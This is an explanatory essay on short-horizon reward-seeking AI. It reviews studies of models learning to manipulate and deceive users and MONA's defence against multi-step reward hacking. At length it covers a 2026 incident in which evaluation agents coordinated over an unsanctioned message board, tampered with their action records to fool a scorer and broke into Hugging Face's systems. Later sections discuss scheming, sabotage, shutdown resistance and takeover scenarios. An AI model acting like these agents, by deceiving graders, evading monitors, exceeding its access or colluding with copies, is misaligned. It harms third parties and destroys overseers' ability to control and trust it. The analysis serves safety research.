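In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. One encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. In the booking setting, models learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

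The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate these users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked 50 random conversations would have about a one in three chance of seeing no susceptible users. Further safety training, or having another model filter out bad examples, helped in some settings but backfired in others and sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

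Each model got its feedback from the current conversation. The harm to the addict or the traveller came later, so it did not affect what the model learned. However, the users were simulated, and real people may be harder to manipulate or more likely to complain.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is evidence that AI systems can persuade people, not that they tend to manipulate graders. Unlike a donor, an engineer reviewing code can run it, so we should expect persuasion to work best on reviewers who have no independent way to check the work.

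An agent may also pressure someone whose decision it needs to finish its task. Across 122 runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded an agent using false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who decides which changes a project accepts. Several apparent strangers asking for the same change are more persuasive than one. This helps a short-horizon agent only if the maintainer decides before the score is final, which could happen if the maintainer replies within an hour but not if the reply takes a month.

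Mallen thinks that an AI monitor that cares only about its own score probably wouldn't collude with the agent it watches, even if both are copies of the same model. The monitor gains nothing from the agent's success, and it risks a low score if developers find that it let something through. Its short horizon helps, because it has no long-term goal in common with the agent. But this gives the monitor a reason to report misbehaviour only while developers can recognise the misbehaviour themselves. Mallen also warns that a capable agent might talk the monitor into letting something through.

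### Scoring one step at a time

Developers can reduce the incentive by changing what the training rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent uses one action to set up an undeserved reward for a later one. Here, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment.

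Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step *t* with its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow:

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA credits it with only two things, the immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

*r*ₜ(immediate) + *r*ₜ(approval)

In MONA, approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the steps make sense to the overseer. In Carlsmith's terms, MONA aims to shrink the incentivized episode to a single step.

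One of their experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and programming problems written in ordinary English. The agent worked in two steps:

1. It wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the correct output. Another model scored them from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem.
2. It wrote a program to solve the problem. Its score, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

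An agent can exploit this by writing correct tests that are too easy. If every test has the same right answer, a program that always returns that answer passes them all. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 0.9 in the first step, and the agent's program then scores 1.0 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.9 and 1.5, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's score, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy.

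Farquhar and colleagues trained agents both ways with identical scoring, repeating each method ten times. The ordinary agents learned to write easy tests and earned high scores, but their programs did badly on thorough, held-back tests. The MONA agents earned lower scores in training but did better on the held-back tests. Both kinds of agent tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

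Another experiment resembles Cohen's camera example. An agent on a small board earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent can score with both blocks if it first pushes one in front of the camera. The second block raises its total if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

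### What MONA can't prevent and what it costs

MONA doesn't stop an agent from deceiving the overseer within a single step. Using the same kind of incentive diagram as Everitt and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control rewards at later steps. But the agent still has an incentive to control its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its action first could help the overseer, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to mislead.

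In the programming experiment, the agent could also cheat within the second step by writing a program that checks for the expected test cases and returns the stored answers. MONA can't prevent this, or flattery, which takes only one reply. The researchers argue that people can often detect single-step deception more easily than multi-step deception, provided that designers keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately. That limits how much work an agent can do between evaluations.

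The approval also must not depend on what happens after the action. This rules out an otherwise attractive remedy for misleading answers that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which overseers see a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. Farquhar and colleagues tested a related idea on loan decisions. One agent summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and its approval depended on the decision that a fixed model then made from the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the fixed model used this information in its decisions.

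Even when MONA removes the incentive for multi-step deception, an agent may have learned it from some other part of its training. Mallen suggests that MONA might also produce agents that care only about the reward for a single action, which would find it harder to carry out a long scheme. He thinks these agents could be as useful as others in ordinary work. But he isn't much reassured by the idea that such an agent would struggle to coordinate its actions, because he considers the arguments for this fragile.

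MONA can also reduce performance. An agent that optimises one step at a time will almost by definition earn less reward than one that optimises the whole episode. In the programming result, lower measured reward went with better work only because the measure was flawed. When the measure is sound, lower reward means worse work. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance.

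For that reason they recommended MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, not for those of January 2025. For the 2025 systems, they advised developers to improve monitoring first, but warned that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving well. The incidents of October 2026 add another difficulty, because monitoring is a weaker alternative if agents can switch it off.

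## Speed and many copies: how much fits into a short window

Monitoring helps only if people have time to act on what it finds, and a fast agent gives them less time. If a developer limits an agent to an hour, it can still do more than an hour of human work. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person does ten hours' worth, and ten such agents can do a hundred hours' worth if the job divides neatly between them.

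### The payback condition for a fast agent

In the earlier payback example, an agent earned one point a minute and needed two minutes to prevent an interruption, so the precaution was worth taking on tasks longer than about 22 minutes. If the agent instead needs only 0.02 minutes (1.2 seconds), the break-even length is much shorter. The chance of interruption is still 20% and the precaution still works nine times in ten, so it saves an average of 0.09 points per minute of the task. The agent breaks even at 0.02 ÷ 0.09 minutes, or about 13 seconds. On the 10-minute task, it now gains about 0.9 points by taking the precaution, instead of losing 1.1.

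Speed doesn't reduce the penalty for getting caught, though. With a 10% chance of losing 40 points, speed lowers the break-even length only from about 67 minutes to about 45. Once a precaution takes almost no time, an agent that cares only about its score has little reason to skip it except the penalty.

The 13-second figure assumes that the chance of interruption stays at 20% however short the task is, which may be wrong if people interrupt agents at a steady rate per hour. Suppose an agent does everything 100 times as fast, including the precaution. If it finishes an hour's work in 36 seconds, the chance of an interruption in that time is only about 0.2%, and the precaution isn't worth taking. If it instead works for the full hour and does 100 times as much, the chance is still 20%, and the precaution saves 540 points on average and uses up 2. So a fast agent has less reason to resist interruption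 if it stops when the job is done, and much more reason if it fills the time available.

### How much work models do, and how fast

METR's time horizons measure tasks in hours of human work, not how fast a model works. METR's most cautious figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours. It warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is of limited use for the most capable models.

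Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, gives a better idea of speed. The port produced more than 500,000 lines in 11 days, or about 45,000 lines a day. An engineer writing 500 lines a day would need about four years to write that much. A port is a favourable case for speed because the old program already shows what the new one has to do.

AI agents can also attack computer networks quickly. The UK AI Security Institute uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of its servers. The comparison is rough, since the networks were different and hundreds of agents took part in the real attack.

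### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. In each exercise, the agent has to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found the instructions allowed only the intended flaw and warned that the agent would fail if it used anything else. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent and had turned off some safeguards to find out what both models could do.

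Many of the exercises were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI found 198 exercises that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. An agent stuck on an impossible exercise gains nothing from ordinary work, so, like the agent without a password, it has little to lose from a very long detour.

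On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its exercise was impossible used an internal OpenAI service to ask other agents for ideas. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all reach this service. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

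The agents also worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any exercise. They could have submitted the flags and received a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so hundreds of them spent the next few days trying to get past that check.

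Some agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning, agents began extracting data from the company's own systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined in, and about 700 took part altogether.

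| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the internal service asking for a missing file |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity, and OpenAI's on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the service down, and staff discover that agents had gained administrator access |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity evaluations on a rebuilt service |
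| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds more join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to start shutting down the evaluation |
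| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

In its later timeline, Hugging Face reported that the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. It recovered about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July, or more than 160 an hour. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to cybersecurity exercises and their solutions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

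### How late OpenAI noticed

OpenAI's agents had been locked out of Hugging Face for six days when the alert of 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The alert was about agents gaining wide access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time the agents took full control of a server and created an administrator account.

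Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that there had been earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the people responsible for incident response still didn't understand how significant the board was. They treated the break-in mainly as a fault in the service and fixed it. The agents had a new board within three days of the rebuilt service coming online.

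The main coordinators of the attack stopped running early on 12 July, a week before the alert. Nothing OpenAI did after 19 July could have affected them, unless it had left their scores open to revision.

A shorter time limit might have helped, since many agents had budgets that let them work for days. But limiting the amount of work would probably have helped more. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets, measured in tokens, were more likely to join the message board. Token counts don't depend on how fast an agent runs.

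Speed can also help defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse the record of it, and that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a model it could run on its own computers.

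### What the agents wanted

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but think most were mainly trying to understand the scorer. They had AI models classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

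| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work, or to divide it up | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
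| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or other agents' attempts. These motives are hard to separate, because a record of another agent's attempt might show both the solution and how the scorer had judged it. But an agent confident that its exercise is impossible has little use for a solution, which supports the view that the scorer mattered more.

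The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which wasn't enough time to check these classifications in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They say it made errors, may have been too charitable to the agents it was reading about, and might have lied.

Other evidence suggests that the agents were concerned about the scorer. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' set of transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% did alter it, though the changes the investigators found were only small tests. When agents explained why they wanted to alter the record, the reason was always to deceive the automatic scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people. A short-horizon agent would behave this way, because anything people discover later can't change its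 score on the current task.

Most of the agents seem to have wanted to pass the current evaluation, and they broke into another company because they thought it might help. They knew this was out of bounds. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited what they did on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did.

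Clearer instructions might have prevented much of this. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. This is evidence against a fixed drive to break in, but the models could also have behaved better because they expected the new setup to penalise break-ins.

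### Why the agents helped one another

An on-episode reward seeker would help another agent only if it expected something in return. Some of the cooperation fits this, because the agents were looking for a way to cheat that would work on any exercise, and each could use whatever the others discovered. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, fought over a shared machine because they had incompatible jobs.

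But shared benefit doesn't explain why agents gave help that could reach others only after their own runs had ended. The scorer ran once an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could watch it run. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the message board at that point, too late for them to use it. Others volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own exercise. Wijk and colleagues also saw little sign of agents using others' work while contributing nothing.

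These sacrifices were often smaller than they seemed. Many of the volunteers had little time left, or believed the scorer would disqualify them because they had already seen a flag obtained by cheating. An agent that expects a score of zero loses nothing by failing, so even a slight reason to help is enough. One agent with a very large budget left worried about giving up its chance, then agreed under pressure from the others: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." However, the agent that first suggested reporting on the scorer removed its own attempt minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its exercise was too great.

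A habit learned in training better explains most of the helping. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official tool, and believes they carried this over to unofficial channels. It also found that some agents had used improvised channels during training and that the training had reinforced this. In one training run, the rate of more serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. During the attack, the agents also copied one another's ways of organising messages and joined whatever work was under way without much deliberation.

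Habit would explain why agents helped even when they couldn't benefit, but not how training produced the habit. An agent that asks for a missing file and receives it may earn a higher score, so training strengthens asking, but the agent that supplies the file earns nothing extra. Perhaps agents that answered requests were also more likely to get answers to their own, or perhaps models learned to cooperate with the official tool and never learned to distinguish the two situations. OpenAI's account doesn't settle this, and the investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose.

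Third, the agents may have been loyal to copies of themselves. Most ran the same model, and they often called the others peers or a collective. However, GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and only 21 of the 100 agents in the table gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. If an agent did care about its copies' scores for their own sake, it cared about something beyond its own episode and wasn't purely an on-episode reward seeker.

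Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying who asks for help and when. An agent that expects something in return should help less as its run nears the end. An agent that is loyal to its copies should help less when the request comes from a different model. An agent acting out of habit should help about as much whoever asks and whenever they ask. OpenAI has restricted access to the internal model, so outsiders can't run this test on it, but they could run it on GPT-5.6 Sol.

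Because the agents cooperated, the project continued after individual agents had stopped. The agent that set up the message board passed its notes to another agent working on the same exercise with a much larger budget. That agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to it. Limiting how long each agent runs therefore doesn't limit how long the group's work lasts if agents can leave things for one another. But purely selfish agents would have less reason to pass on their notes, and agents can cooperate much more easily on a cheat they can all use than on a takeover.

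Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do together, and recommends testing whether a whole team of agents stops when told to. This matters for short tasks because agents can share methods. A single agent might need two hours to find a way around a restriction, which is too long for a one-hour task. If another agent has already posted a method, using it may take seconds.

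### Serious damage without a takeover

The attack did harm whether or not any of the agents wanted control over people. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents gained little, since the attack produced hardly anything that helped them deceive the scorer. As in the payback model, an agent's potential gain doesn't limit the damage it may do to others.

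At a summit in November 2026, Russell said that loss-of-control events had so far happened in cyberspace but "could easily occur in financial markets", according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also says that several US banks are reportedly restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop them.

Automated systems have already caused sudden damage in a market. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices were already falling that afternoon when a large seller started a program to sell futures contracts tied to an index of American shares. The program sold faster when trading volume was high, on the assumption that high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. Within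 minutes, the market had lost about a trillion dollars in value, and some shares were trading for one cent.

The programs had very short horizons, and none of them was seeking power. Each followed a rule that made sense on an ordinary day, and the damage came from how they reacted to one another. People could not have responded quickly enough, but an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

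The comparison with AI agents fails in several ways. The trading programs didn't break into anything or try to get around a safeguard, whereas OpenAI's agents planned an attack and divided up the work. The market also recovered most of its losses the same day, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but nobody can undo the copying of private data that way. The attack on Hugging Face took days, not minutes, so people would have had time to stop it if they had recognised what was happening.

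The safeguard in 2010 was also simple to automate, because a price is a single number that a computer can monitor. Developers have no equally good measure of whether an agent is misbehaving, although they could stop a run automatically when its volume of activity becomes unusual. On 4 July, OpenAI's staff discovered the first break-in by accident, because the agents' traffic overwhelmed the internal service. OpenAI restarted the evaluations three days later.

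## Whether a short-horizon agent would seize control from people

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have wanted only to pass an evaluation. A takeover, in which AI systems deprive humanity of control over its future, is a far larger undertaking. An agent that cares only about its current episode has a reason to attempt one only if three things are true:

1. The takeover can succeed before the episode ends.
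2. Success would raise the agent's score.
3. Nothing easier would raise the score as much.

The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a successful takeover guarantees a score of 1, and a failed one scores 0. The expected score from attempting a takeover then equals its chance of success. If the agent expects 0.9 from honest work and 0.95 from fooling the grader, it should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 95% sure of succeeding.

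An agent with an impossible task has much less to lose. If its best alternative is worth 0.02, a 3% chance of a successful takeover is enough to make the attempt worthwhile. But if the agent cares at all about the people it would harm, it needs a higher chance of success than these figures.

A more capable agent would be more likely to succeed in seizing control, but it would also do its task better and fool its grader more easily. Much of the disagreement about short-horizon agents is over which of these abilities improves faster.

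### Why schemers are more dangerous

Carlsmith finds schemers more frightening than on-episode reward seekers. But he expects a reward seeker to seize control of whatever assigns its reward if it gets the chance, and he suggests that developers avoid giving it the chance. He is mainly concerned with early systems, about as capable as people, that can't yet take over but could do a lot of useful safety research.

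One of his reasons is timing. Suppose that no AI could take over, or seize control of the reward process, for at least another six months. A reward seeker whose episode is shorter than that has no reason to help prepare a takeover, whereas a schemer might start preparing now. If the reward seeker learned that other AIs were planning a takeover, and it could raise its score by telling people, it would tell them. But it would do so only for the score, so the plotters could also keep it quiet by offering it reward.

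A schemer may also do damage while people are still in control. It could leave security holes in a company's code for later use, or produce safety research that it knows will fail. Carlsmith calls this *early undermining*. A reward seeker gains nothing from it but may do poor work, and Carlsmith thinks the difference between poor work and sabotage matters. He compares the reward seeker to a programmer whose software impresses a non-technical boss despite its bugs, and the schemer to one whose software embezzles the company's money.

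Reward seekers should also be more willing than schemers to show what they can do. Suppose developers want to know whether a model can hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. They can easily check for the banana and give full reward if it appears, so a reward seeker has no reason to hold back, whereas a schemer might pretend that it can't.

Schemers and reward seekers may differ less in practice. Carlsmith points out that schemers might be too afraid of getting caught to try to seize control until they were extremely confident of success. While they waited, they would behave more like reward seekers.

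### Honest tests

Carlsmith credits Holden Karnofsky with observing that developers can get a reward seeker to reveal itself by offering it reward for bad behaviour. In an *honest test*, developers openly give the AI a bad option that really will earn it a high score, and see whether the AI takes it. They might let it control every part of the process that assigns its reward, or put it in an episode where lying earns reward and the AI has good evidence of this.

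An honest test differs from a trap, in which developers trick the AI into thinking it has a chance to escape. A sufficiently capable AI may recognise a trap. It gains nothing by recognising an honest test, because taking the bad option is still the best way to get what it wants.

Honest tests work less well on schemers because developers don't know what a schemer wants, and so don't know what to offer it. They could give it a large, secure computing cluster and see what it does, but it may want something that no cluster can provide, or it may prefer to wait for a better opportunity. If a model turns out to be a reward seeker, developers at least know what it wants and can predict how it will respond to incentives.

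The AI has to believe the offer, though. In his earlier essay for Redwood Research, Mallen says an AI could reasonably suspect that developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and then train against what it did. Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the AI to trust them, but he warns that both might fail. The AI also has to care about the kind of reward on offer. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants training to reinforce its current behaviour. If the developers plan to train against whatever the test reveals, a high score gives that model no reason to reveal anything.

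Developers also have to decide what to do with a model that fails. If they train it on the test results, it may learn not to believe honest tests. They may also end up with what Mallen calls an *influence-seeker*, an AI that wants its own way of thinking to survive selection and would turn down the reward to avoid discovery. Mallen thinks a company in a race would have three bad options: use a visibly misaligned model, train away the warning signs, or fall behind. An honest test is therefore better for detecting a reward seeker than for removing one.

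### When the episode is longer than it looks

Carlsmith's comparison depends on episodes being short, and he doubts they will stay short. Developers want AI systems that can do long tasks, so they may well train them on long episodes. A reward seeker with a long episode can have reasons to behave like a schemer. If people who discovered its aims would shut it down or modify it before the episode ended, it has a reason to hide those aims until then.

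An AI could also care about its score without a time limit. In Carlsmith's example, the AI wants to make sure nobody ever edits a number stored in a database. The episode may have lasted ten minutes, but someone could change the number next year or in a century, so the AI has a reason to gain power and keep it. Carlsmith wouldn't call this AI an on-episode reward seeker, though he considers the two closely related.

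He warns that developers could encourage this by changing the rewards for old episodes, since an AI might learn to protect its reward from later changes. This complicates the idea of withholding a score until developers have checked the logs. If they can revise the score whenever they discover something, the AI's interest in the outcome may never end, so to limit its horizon they would need to set a date after which the score is final.

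Whether the AI would seize control also depends on which part of the reward process it cares about. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that cares about the output of a real process, such as the number a computer will record, from one that cares about what imagined judges would think of its behaviour. The first has a clear incentive to interfere with the computer. The second can't tamper with imaginary judges, so it is less clear what it would do.

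Mallen asks how large an episode the AI believes it is in. If it gets its reward after building a single training exercise, it probably can't take over before then. If it regards everything it does for a company over many months as one episode, it might be able to. A single reward can also depend on work from many separate conversations.

Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes how this could happen by accident. Suppose a company keeps training its AI on the AI's everyday work and scores each action by how much it probably contributed to the success of the whole project. This is a sensible way to improve the AI's work, but the AI may come to treat the whole project as its current task. All the copies working on the project would then share a goal.

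It is also unclear what a reward seeker would do when nobody is training it and there is no reward to seek. It might act as if it could still be in training, or fall back on its other motives.

Mallen and his colleague Anders Woodruff have estimated which kind of reward seeker developers are most likely to produce in the near future. They put 55% on AIs that care only about reward in the current episode. They put another 20% on AIs that care about reward beyond the episode but don't try to protect that goal from training, and 25% on AIs that do protect it by behaving well until training is over. These numbers are based on their judgement rather than on measurements.

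One reason they favour on-episode reward seekers is that training episodes increasingly affect one another. For example, developers may reward an AI in one episode for confessing that it cheated in another. An AI that cares about its score in both may stay quiet to protect the other score and miss the reward for confessing, so training would push it towards caring only about the current episode. However, an AI that wants to get through training has more reason to pass developers' tests. Even these estimates give a 45% chance that a reward seeker would have a longer horizon than the safety argument assumes.

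Real systems may also have mixed motives. In such cases, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the mixture produces the behaviour that makes schemers dangerous, such as faking good behaviour in an honest test or supporting a takeover that happens after the episode. Mallen suggests in an earlier essay that the answer will vary. An AI with only a slight interest in long-term power would probably still take a large reward in an honest test, but that interest could be enough to make it leave a security hole in some code if doing so hardly affected its score.

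### Why an AI trained for reward might take over

Ajeya Cotra makes the opposite case in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company, Magma, that trains an AI, Alex, to do scientific research on a computer. Alex learns first by prediction and imitation, then by reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, with people judging much of its work. The reinforcement learning pushes Alex to maximise reward up to the end of the current episode.

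Cotra assumes that the training works well enough for copies of Alex to transform science and, if they tried, to defeat humanity. She also assumes that Magma is in a hurry and takes only basic safety measures. She doesn't necessarily consider this realistic, but wants to show what would happen without special effort. Her argument goes as follows:

1. Alex understands its own training, including the psychology of the people who judge it.
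2. Those people are sometimes wrong or biased, so Alex sometimes gets more reward by misleading them than by being honest.
3. Safety training removes the bad behaviour that people can recognise, but it doesn't remove Alex's reason to mislead them when they can't.
4. Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work. They think faster than people, and their research makes it possible to run more and better copies.
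5. People lose track of what the copies are doing. Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 trying to follow a speeded-up film of everything that happened up to 2022.
6. Magma then has to base rewards on crude signs of success, such as whether profits are rising. The best way for Alex to maximise reward becomes seizing the power to decide future rewards permanently.

Her argument gives a reason to think that a takeover could fit into an episode. If research that would normally take decades takes weeks, an AI might gain enough power in a few weeks to defeat people. However, the fifth step also makes a takeover less necessary, because people lose understanding and become easier to fool. An AI that needs only to make profits appear to be rising could falsify the accounts, which is much easier than taking over the world.

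The last step also requires Alex to care about future rewards, although Cotra defines reward as ending with the current episode. Carlsmith says her discussion isn't clear enough about this difference, and that people sometimes move too quickly from an AI that wants the reward that training encourages to one that wants to maximise reward for all time. An AI that cares only about reward within a one-day episode gains nothing from controlling rewards after that day.

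Cotra also thinks that most motives Alex might have other than reward would lead it to seek control, and that punishing failed attempts would probably select for AIs that wait for a better moment. These points give more reason to worry that training won't produce a short-horizon agent than to think that such an agent would take over.

### When force is more reliable than trust

Mallen considers a broader family of AIs that he calls *fitness-seekers*, which want to do well by the measures used in training and evaluation. Reward seekers are the best-known kind, and influence-seekers are another. Some fitness-seekers may care only about the reward for a single action. He describes three properties that make fitness-seekers safer than schemers, and argues that each can fail.

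| Property | Why it is reassuring | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Little ambition | People can often give these AIs what they want at almost no cost | Taking it by force may become more reliable than depending on people |
| Selfishness | One copy would inform on another to raise its own score | Copies can pool their efforts if all of them would benefit |
| Noticeability | They misbehave early, when people can still respond | Developers may carry on regardless, or teach the AI to hide its misbehaviour |

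Mallen calls the first failure *outcome enforcement*. An AI may want something people could very easily give it, such as a high score, but still prefer not to rely on them, because people are unpredictable and may be in the middle of a chaotic shift in power. A sufficiently capable AI could secure its score by taking control. This might not take much fighting if earlier AIs had already hidden what was happening inside the company. The AI could steer the company's work in its own direction while the developers believed nothing was wrong.

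In the calculation at the start, suppose people would give the AI its score 97% of the time. The AI then gains by taking over if its chance of success is above 97%, however little it wants. A system far more capable than people could have such a chance.

An AI whose episode ends tonight needs people to be reliable only until then, and it can probably secure its score more easily by controlling the grader than by controlling humanity. An AI has more reason to seize control from people when they can revise the score later or when the episode is very long. Mallen is somewhat sceptical that on-episode reward seeking would directly motivate an AI to take over the entire world. He thinks distrust of people would matter especially to AIs that care about doing well in the long term.

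The obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. Suppose ten selfish copies each do part of a takeover, and the last one ends up in control of the rewards. It already has what it wanted, so it has no selfish reason to reward the other nine. If they foresee this, they won't help. Each copy would also prefer to let the others risk getting caught.

In his earlier essay, Mallen explains why this obstacle could easily fail, even for AIs that care about a single action. Rewarding the helpers would take almost no resources, so a little goodwill towards them, or a habit of making good deals, would be enough to motivate it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often helped one another with no prospect of repayment, which supports his argument, though a takeover would require far more planning and trust.

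How much it helps to notice misbehaviour depends on what people do about it. Mallen worries that AIs may never misbehave badly enough to make companies stop, perhaps because people get used to each small increase. But he also thinks early misbehaviour could give developers the evidence they need to justify pausing or proceeding more slowly and carefully.

He has another reservation about his own argument. By the time AIs can take over, they may no longer be fitness-seekers, because competition and reflection may have given them more ambitious goals.

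### Other routes to losing control

Mallen describes three other ways fitness-seekers could contribute to a catastrophe, none of which requires a short-horizon agent to take over within its own episode.

*Potemkin work* is work that looks good but isn't. An AI that wants a good score has a reason to do well only at what somebody might check. Research on making AI more capable is fairly easy to check, because developers can see whether performance improves. Safety research is harder to check, so AIs might speed up capabilities progress while leaving people with false confidence about safety. A short horizon makes this worse, because the AI doesn't care about faults that people find after it gets its score. Developers could partly correct this by basing rewards on longer-term results, but that would lengthen the AI's horizon.

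*Instability* means that an AI's goals change while it is in use. The danger then comes from agents that no longer have a short horizon. One copy might develop a long-term goal, by chance or because somebody gave it an ambitious task, and then spread that goal to other copies through shared notes or code. Short-horizon agents may be especially vulnerable because they have little reason to protect their goals from change, and an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit them.

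These AIs are easy to satisfy, so anyone who can offer a high score, including a criminal or a more ambitious AI, may be able to manipulate them into helping. This works even on an agent with a very short horizon if the score arrives during the episode. Mallen also considers that whoever ends up in power might reward past helpers, but that promise would appeal only to an AI that cares about rewards further in the future.

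### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Palisade's experiments show that some models resist shutdown in the middle of a task. Thorstad explains that this resistance gives no reason to think an AI would try to disempower people. It does answer the objection that people could simply switch off an AI that tried, since an AI that resists shutdown is harder to stop.

Thorstad considers two ways to fill this gap. The first is that an agent might take resources from people who could limit its options, in order to keep those options open. But he cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could also close off options, by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. The second is to say that an agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power by definition. But the best-known theorem defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted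 to save the whales would also seek power in this sense.

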